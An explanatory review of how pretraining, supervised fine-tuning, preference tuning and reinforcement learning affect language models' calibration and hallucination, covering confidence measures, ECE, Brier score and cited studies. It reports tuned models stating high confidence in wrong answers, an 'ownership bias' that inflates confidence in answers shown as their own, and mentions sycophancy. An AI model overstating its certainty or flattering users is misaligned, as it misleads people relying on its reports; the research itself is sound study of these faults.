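# Which training stage makes language models overconfident and more prone to hallucinate

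## The training stages, and how confidence and false answers are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Many recent models go through another stage that teaches them to reason at length before answering. The finished models still produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. They also tend to be overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their confidence implies.

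Overconfidence and hallucination are different faults. A model that gets half its answers wrong, but gives each a probability of one half, hallucinates often without being overconfident. A model that gets only one answer in twenty wrong may still give no sign of which one. A training stage can change either fault without the other, so a claim that a stage is to blame has to specify which one changed and how it was measured. Developers seldom publish figures on how reliable their models' confidence is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such figures in any of them, though the earlier GPT-4 report had included some. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who work largely with models whose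 weights are public.

### What each stage rewards

Pretraining, the first stage, trains the network to predict the next token in a text. The penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. When the network can't predict which of two continuations will follow, it minimizes its average penalty by giving each a probability equal to its true frequency. This is one reason to expect reliable probabilities from a base model, meaning a model that has only been pretrained. Some papers also use "base" for any checkpoint (saved version of the model) from which their own training started.

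Even a base model in the strict sense can already have been trained on the kind of text that later stages use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The family's base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data covering mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data.

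Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same token-by-token penalty to example answers, which trains the model to imitate them. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied SFT to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with about 940,000 prompts.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour whichever answer a judge prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Lambert and colleagues used DPO on about 354,000 comparisons between outputs from their own SFT model and from other models.

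Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a final answer that passes an automatic check, such as a match with the known solution of a mathematics problem. A common algorithm for it is GRPO, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out in full. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into "advantages":

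$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model's confidence does not enter the reward. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation. (DeepSeek also paid a reward for correct formatting, which leaves this point as it was.)

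Lambert and colleagues released a checkpoint of Tülu 3 after every training stage, so researchers can compare them to find which stage caused a change. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure entities, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 29.3% after SFT, 29.3% after DPO and 29.1% after RLVR. Its knowledge of rare facts hardly changes, but accuracy doesn't show whether its confidence in the other 71% of answers changed, so other measures are needed.

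### Routes to a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before its answer. Developers train such models with different combinations of stages, and *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) groups them by whether they used SFT followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or SFT alone. DeepSeek's family includes all three kinds. The company made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, without SFT. R1 began with SFT on worked reasoning examples, followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then sampled new answers from that checkpoint and kept the good ones for another round of SFT. This round used about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A last round of reinforcement learning followed, and its final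 400 steps included rewards from a preference model, so R1's "RL stage" is partly preference tuning.

The remaining route is distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger model's written reasoning as SFT data for a smaller one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, is Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on R1's 800,000 samples. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek ran no reinforcement learning on the distilled models. R1 itself, however, had extensive reinforcement learning. If a distilled model is overconfident, it learned this by imitating its teacher, but the overconfidence may have started in the teacher's reinforcement learning.

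Models sold under the same brand may be trained differently. Alibaba's large Qwen3 models followed something like the R1 recipe, while Qwen3-8B is a distilled model. Some models combine both methods. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) uses DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B because their starting checkpoints were available for comparison. Other teams made both models by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled models. A model that answers without a chain of thought may also have been built from a reasoning model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a chain of thought, starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons. Comparing Instruct with Think therefore does not isolate the effect of training on reasoning, because both had it. Olmo 3 RL-Zero gives a cleaner comparison because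 it goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

### Reading a model's confidence

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Calibration describes many answers taken together and is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers to doubt. Checking calibration requires a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for every answer. The verdict usually comes with the benchmark, while the confidence depends on how it is measured.

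One can measure a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question from a single token. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, show the model a question with four lettered options and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D where the answer belongs. The letters avoid a problem with free text that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. A model could split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low probability for either wording would be little evidence that it doubted the answer.

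Free-text answers have many tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. This product shrinks with every word. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60. Researchers therefore often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean:

$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

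Here $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The same ten tokens now score 0.95. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean, while *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines its token-based confidence as the plain product of the token probabilities. Both measures are called sequence probability.

Kadavath and colleagues proposed a measure called P(True) to get around the problem of wording. After the model answers a question, the researcher shows it its own answer and asks whether that answer is true. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". This turns any short answer into a two-way choice, whatever its phrasing or length. The measure is weakened by models' tendency to rate their own answers as plausible.

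All of these need access to the model's internal probabilities, which ordinary users do not have. Users instead see verbalised confidence, where the model writes that it is 90% sure, for example, or picks a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assign them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Current models tend to state high percentages. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) had a stated confidence above 80 and only 15 had one below 50. This does not show how often answers with a stated confidence above 80 are wrong, because that also depends on how many right answers were given with the same confidence.

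Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer, instead of relying on the confidence it reports. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put the same question to a model 100 times, sampling at the model's own probabilities, and treat the share of the most frequent answer as its confidence. This takes 100 runs per question, but it works on closed models.

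Different measures of confidence can give different results for the same model. Wei and colleagues found that every model they tested overstated its confidence when asked for a percentage. Yet for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the frequency of an answer across repeated samples roughly matched its chance of being right. Whether o1-preview was overconfident therefore depends on the measure, and so does whether a training stage made a model overconfident.

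### Scoring the match between confidence and accuracy

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

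A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence each and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. After further training, it answers the same questions with 99% confidence each and gets 80 right, so the ECE falls to 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19. Calibration has improved slightly by this measure, but errors have gone from three times as common as the model's confidence implied (30 rather than 10) to twenty times as common (20 rather than 1). A user who double-checks every answer below 95% confidence would have caught all 30 of the old errors but will catch none of the 20 new ones.

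Ma and colleagues point out that ECE can fall during reinforcement learning simply because accuracy rises. They add a positive calibration error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so that a reduction in underconfidence is not mistaken for a reduction in overconfidence. This does not help in the example above, because the single bin is overconfident both times and the new score is again 0.20, then 0.19.

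The Brier score does away with bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster can minimise it only by giving the true frequencies. ECE lacks this property, since a model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer gets an ECE of zero. In the example, the Brier score also improves, from 0.250 to 0.196, because the model gets ten more answers right. But the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, $-\ln$ of the probability given to the actual outcome, worsens from 0.76 to 0.93, because it is far larger for an error at 99% confidence than for one at 90%. Since the two scores can disagree, it is safer to report accuracy, average confidence and the number of confident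 errors side by side. Huang and colleagues count wrong answers whose geometric-mean probability is at least 0.95, and a similar count rises from 0 to 20 in the example.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which the measures above do not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In the example, every answer has the same confidence at each stage, so AUROC is 0.5 both before and after tuning. If the 80 right answers instead had confidence 0.99 after tuning and the 20 wrong ones had 0.97, the ECE would still be 0.19, but AUROC would be 1, and a user could catch every error by rejecting answers with confidence below 0.98.

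How much blame a training stage deserves depends partly on whether it lowers AUROC. If a stage raises all confidences but keeps their order, AUROC stays the same. The confidences still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before, and a simple rescaling can correct the overconfidence. If AUROC falls, confidence has become a worse guide to which answers are right, and rescaling will not fix that.

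ECE figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count the confidence in all four options of each question, so the low probabilities of the rejected options also affect the score. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers and, for multiple choice, count only the option the model rates highest. ECE can also vary widely within one paper, depending on how confidence is read from the model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues find an ECE of 0.06 for the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B when they read the answer letters. The same base model scores 0.02 with P(True), 0.35 with verbal phrases and 0.46 with stated percentages. A paper that reads one version of a model by its token probabilities and another by its stated percentages can therefore show a large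 change in calibration even without any training.

### Counting false answers

Papers also differ on whether they calculate the false-answer rate over all questions or only over those the model attempted. Suppose model X answers 50 of 100 questions, 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the rest. Model Y answers all 100, 55 correctly and 45 wrongly. Y has higher accuracy, 55% compared with 40%, but also a higher false-answer rate. Y's rate is 45% by either measure, while X's is 10% of all questions and 20% of attempted ones. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) writes the per-question rate as $W/N$ and the per-attempt rate as $W/(C+W)$, where $W$ is the number of wrong answers, $C$ the number of correct ones and $N$ the number of questions.

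*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 hard factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses a different denominator. Its hallucination rate divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly correctly or declined to answer. The rate measures what the model does when it lacks the answer. X scores 10 in 60, or 17%, and Y scores 100% because it never abstains.

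In real data, the choice of denominator often changes which model looks worse. Wei and colleagues graded every answer on SimpleQA, their set of 4,326 short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their 2024 results for two pairs of models are enough to calculate all three rates.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong, per question | Wrong, per attempt | Wrong, per question not answered correctly |
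|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (invented) | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Y (invented) | 55% | 0% | 45% | 45% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 61% | 48% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 91% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 89% | 69% |

Claude 3 Opus gives fewer false answers per question than o1-preview but more per attempt. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini know about equally little. o1-mini gives far fewer false answers per question because it declines more than a quarter of the time, but when it answers, it is wrong almost as often as GPT-4o-mini. It is hardly more likely to decline the questions it would get wrong. A training stage that taught a model to decline at random would produce the same pattern, and someone who looked only at the rate per question would conclude that the stage had made the model more truthful.

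Differences in how often models decline to answer can account for most of a gap in their hallucination rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a knowledge graph, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both give answers that match the facts 38.80% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate is 30.00% and Gemma's is 58.67%, because Llama declines to answer more often.

The hallucination rate of Jackson and colleagues is the easiest to misread, because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has an accuracy of 39% on their benchmark and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered 81% of the remaining 61% wrongly, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku has an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which comes to about 22% of all questions. If partly correct answers are left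 out, a little under 60% of the answers each model gives are wrong. Haiku is much better at declining when it does not know, but the answers it does give are no more reliable than GPT-5's.

Instructions and grading rules also affect these measurements. Jackson and colleagues tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that often declines under such a prompt may not do so without it. SimpleQA's graders mark a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges it, as in "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure." A training stage that taught a model to hedge its guesses could therefore improve its verbalised confidence without changing its SimpleQA score.

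### Answer length and chains of thought

Training changes how much a model writes, which can look like a change in confidence. A base model with a few examples in its prompt will often answer "Paris" and stop. Suppose it gives that token a probability of 0.97. After SFT, the model answers "The capital is Paris", with 0.75 for "The", 0.80 for "capital", 0.90 for "is" and the same 0.97 for "Paris". The geometric mean of the token probabilities drops to 0.85, though the model is as confident in the fact as before. At a threshold of 0.95, the answer no longer counts as confident, or as a confident error if it is wrong. Huang and colleagues found this in one of their series, where an SFT checkpoint that answered in full sentences seemed more cautious than its base model.

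The average can also err in the other direction. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 to the year in a ten-token sentence and 0.99 to each of the other nine tokens, the geometric mean is 0.88, which suggests fairly high confidence in a date that the model is mostly guessing. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) warns of this masking, and adds that averaging can over-correct the bias of the bare product and penalise short answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that in long outputs, average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after position 20. Extra words lower the average when they are filler around a short fact, but can raise it in a long text. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) concludes that dividing by length removes only some of the bias.

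Huang and colleagues' remedy is to compute the entropy of the answer's first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. This doesn't depend on the answer's length, but it does depend on its style. If the tuned model has learned to open with "The", the first token carries no factual information, and models give unusually high probability to stock openings, as the decoding study also found. First-token entropy is therefore a fair way to compare checkpoints that answer in the same form, but if one is terse and the other chatty, it partly measures that difference in style.

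Chains of thought raise a harder problem. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, the answer is usually there in the reasoning, and the last few tokens only copy it. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) leaves those tokens out of its confidence measure for this reason, and *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found the same pull towards certainty in models that read images. A little probability theory shows what goes wrong. A model's overall probability for answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the chains $r$ it might have written:

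$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

If 60 of 100 chains arrive at Lyon and 40 at Marseille, and the model then gives 0.99 to whichever city the chain reached, a researcher who samples one chain and reads the answer token records a confidence of 0.99. The model's overall probability for Lyon is about 0.60. The answer token's probability is $p(a \mid x)$ for a base model that answers at once, but $p(a \mid x, r)$ for a reasoning model. Comparing the two would suggest that confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.99 even if both models gave each city the same overall probability.

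Repeated sampling avoids this problem, since the share of runs that end in Lyon estimates $p(a \mid x)$ for both models. Averaging confidence over the reasoning itself seems to take less compute, but it brings back the length problem. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems from a small open reasoning model and scored each chain by its lowest average confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. The score mostly tracked the chain's length. Once Mallappa accounted for length, the score carried no information about whether the answer was right.

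Another option is to turn the reasoning off. The Olmo 3 diversity study starts each checkpoint's output with an empty thought block, so that the model must answer directly. This makes the answer tokens comparable across stages, and separates the effect of training on the weights from the effect of the written reasoning. However, the Think checkpoints were not trained to answer in this format, which may account for some of any change in their confidence.

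## Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Researchers can measure how much later training changed a model's confidence by asking the same questions of the base model and the finished model its developer built from it. This comparison doesn't show which stage caused the change, because the finished model has usually gone through several. By September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense could state the main result as common knowledge: base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and instruction tuning and RLHF make their calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Some papers use "instruction tuning" to mean only SFT, while others use it for all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

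### Early evidence from multiple choice

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on MMLU and on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. When the prompt listed lettered answer options, the probabilities the largest model gave its answers were close to how often those answers were right. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It also depended heavily on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration got much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When they asked a model, without examples, whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "true", called P(True), was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%.

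In a quick side experiment, they tested models that had gone through RLHF. These looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. The adjustment uses a number $T$, called the temperature, to flatten the probabilities $p_i$ of the options:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of $T = 2.5$. At that setting, a model that had given 0.97 to one letter and 0.01 to each of the other three gives 0.68 and 0.11 instead. The order of the options stays the same, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated these models' confidence without making it uninformative. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature could not repair.

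The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023), which plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU for both the pretrained model and the finished one. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. The finished model's ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. OpenAI released no intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders could not tell which part of the later training caused the increase.

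### Why predicting the next token leads to calibration

The pretraining penalty is lowest when probabilities match true frequencies, which helps explain the good calibration of base models. In the Apple paper *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that a miscalibrated model could lower its penalty with a simple change. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average penalty for the split between right and wrong is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$, which would fall to 0.673 if it gave 0.6 instead. Lowering these probabilities would make the model better at predicting text, so training should push it to do so.

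With a lettered question, the change affects a single token. A free answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the model has to adjust all of them together. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore group a model's possible outputs by meaning and define its confidence $c$ as the total probability of every wording of its most likely answer. They then consider adjustments of the form

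$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)}$$

for every wording $z$ of that answer, with all other outputs left alone before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The function $\tau$ sets how far to raise or lower the answer at each level of confidence. In the example, $\tau(0.7) \approx -0.44$ takes 0.7 down to 0.6. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no choice of $\tau$ would lower its average penalty.

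Applying this to real models is partly conjecture, because it assumes that pretraining finds any improvement the network could easily learn. For this improvement to be easy, the model must be able to estimate how likely it is to end up at Paris before it generates anything, since the adjustment already changes the probabilities of the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates at every point in its answer would need only a small addition to make the adjustment, but they do not prove that training will find it.

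The argument requires that the model was trained with the token-by-token penalty, that the questions resemble its training text, and that the model can predict its own spread of answers from the question alone. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fails the second condition, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration there. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found that their large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options had letter labels.

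### From lettered options to free answers

To test the theory on open-ended answers, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, they put five solved examples in the prompt, sampled 50 responses and grouped them by meaning, in some settings using another language model. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct.

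Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a full sentence. The multiple-choice result therefore carries over to short free answers, at least with examples in the prompt and with confidence measured by repeated sampling. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were clearly better calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, but here small base models, some with under a billion parameters, were about as well calibrated as large ones.

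Many tuned models were overconfident on the same questions. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration once developers train with a different objective, but it doesn't predict overconfidence either, and a tuned model could still be calibrated by luck or by design. Nakkiran and colleagues first wrote that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration, although in the model family they examined most closely, built on Mistral 7B, calibration broke after DPO, which is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, they changed the phrase to "instruction-tuning procedures". The broader wording fits the evidence better, since most of their comparisons were between a base model and a finished one.

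Chains of thought worsen calibration even in base models, but mostly by making them underconfident. On a math problem, 30 of 50 chains might reach the right answer while the other 20 reach different wrong ones. The most common answer is then right, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.6. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far lower. Tuned models that reasoned before answering were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

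The theory's explanation is that a model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by adding a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and training them to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the spread of answers the model would produce. Calibration was good where this prediction was accurate and poor where it wasn't. This supports the mechanism better than the main results alone, because it tests the third condition directly. The test covers one model family and one dataset.

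Even with repeated sampling, some of the difference between a base model and a reasoning model may be an effect of reasoning that the base model would also show if it wrote out its steps.

### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

Good calibration does not prevent hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for what they call arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday and where. They deliberately chose a setting that favours the model. The training documents contain no errors, each holds at most one such fact, and the model writes without a prompt.

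The proof rests on a statistical estimate that goes back to 1953. If a large share of the facts in a sample occur only once, then many more facts must exist that the sample missed. The share of documents whose fact appears exactly once, $\widehat{MF}$, is a good estimate of how often the next true document would contain a fact that the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to match the frequencies of real text, so it must give roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen. But it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more plausible false statements about lunches than true ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data, and provided that no unseen fact is far more likely than the rest,

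$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. With a million documents the last term is 0.007. If half the documents contain a fact that occurs nowhere else, and the false alternatives greatly outnumber the facts, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in about 49% of what it writes on such matters.

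This is compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured. A calibrated model asked where a stranger had lunch might spread its probability over a hundred restaurants, giving each about 1%. Whichever one it names is almost certainly wrong, but the model isn't overconfident, because its confidence in that answer was only 1%. A user who sees the answer without the probability can't tell that the model's confidence was so low.

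The bound does not apply to every kind of error. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles or to get arithmetic wrong, since most such references appear many times in the training data and arithmetic follows rules. Models make both kinds of error, so there must be other causes.

Kalai and Vempala's inequality also allows a model to hallucinate less if it is miscalibrated in this sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a follow-up by Kalai, Vempala and two others, limits the claim of inevitability to base models. A tuned model could, for instance, decline to answer far more often than people do in ordinary text. Kalai and Vempala reprint the two GPT-4 plots as an example of such a trade-off, in which later training lowered the rate of hallucination and worsened calibration. They add, however, that the plots concern a multiple-choice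 test and not the kind of calibration in their theorem. The plots are therefore weak evidence for the trade-off. The theorem does rule out the inference that a model must hallucinate more after tuning because its ECE has risen.

### Separating the weights from the chat template

A tuned model normally receives its input in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's replies. A base model has no such template, so the usual comparison changes both the weights and the prompt format, and either could cause a difference between the models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects using six pairs of open models. They gave each tuned model the same MMLU questions twice, once in its template and once as the plain text they had given the base model. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter.

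| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
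| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the template added another 1.1. The Brier score, which improves with accuracy, still got worse at both steps. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the change in the weights is the main cause of the worse calibration and the template a lesser one.

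That holds for the average, and for the Qwen and Gemma models individually, but not for Llama. In Llama 3.1 8B, tuning added 5.1 points and the template added 4.9. In the 70B version, tuning added 2.2 points and the template added 2.9. Gemma 3 4B, where tuning alone added 32 points, raises the average considerably. Someone who compared Llama's base and chat models in their usual formats would attribute about twice as much of the change to training as this experiment supports.

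Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their scores as covering the confidence in all four options, but the numbers fit a calculation on the chosen answer alone. The tuned Gemma 3 4B, used with its template, is right 58% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.416. Over all four options, a model with that accuracy could score no higher than about 0.32, because the four probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If its ECE of 0.42 also covers only the chosen answer, the model gives nearly all its probability to one letter on nearly every question, and that letter is wrong 42% of the time. OpenAI's ECE of 0.074 for GPT-4 does cover all four options, which tends to make ECE smaller, so the two studies' values can't be compared directly, although both show a change in the same direction.

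The experiment shows that most of the overconfidence in these tuned models is in their weights. It treats everything after pretraining as one step, so it can't show whether SFT, preference tuning or reinforcement learning caused the overconfidence. Because base models are better calibrated, researchers have used them to correct the confidence of their tuned versions. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) is one example.

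### Answers presented as the model's own

A chat template also marks who wrote each part of the text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that this affects the model's confidence. To test this, they placed the same answer to an MMLU question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They then measured the tuned model's confidence that the answer was correct, using P(True), a stated percentage and a choice of phrase. They did this for all four options of each question, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen.

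All six models assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The average rise was 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with phrases. ECE rose by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points, respectively. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, so the increase did not help distinguish them. Stated confidence rose by only about 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B, while the percentages rose by 35 points in Qwen3 30B.

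Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, favouring the answers in the user's message. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since otherwise it would have given a different one. This reasoning would have some merit if the model had produced the answer, but the researchers had written it into the assistant's turn themselves, and it was wrong three times out of four. The prompts for percentages and phrases also differ slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, so the answer's position may not account for the whole effect.

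The bias also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on a version of MMLU without options, where the average rise in confidence ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points depending on the test and the measure. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, also showed it, with rises of 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases. These further tests compare two ways of asking a tuned model and include no base models, so they don't show whether tuning does the same damage on free answers as on multiple choice. The sampling experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues remain better evidence on that question.

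Moving the answer to the user's message is an easy way to improve tuned models' calibration. With P(True), it lowers their average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19, which closes about half the gap to the base models' 0.10. With phrases, it lowers average ECE from 0.50 to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34. A good part of the overconfidence that tuned models express in words therefore depends on how they are asked.

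### Base models and stated confidence

The base models' score of 0.34 is itself poor, so the claim that base models are calibrated needs qualifying. With stated percentages, the six base models' ECEs range from 0.17 to 0.52 and average 0.39. This average can be fairly compared with the P(True) average of 0.10, because both cover all four options of every question.

The argument from the pretraining penalty concerns the probability that a model assigns to an answer, so it gives no reason to expect better from a base model's stated confidence. When a base model continues the text "how confident are you?" with a number, it is predicting what number would come next in a document, and nothing in pretraining ties that number to how often the model is right. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not yet cover stated confidence.

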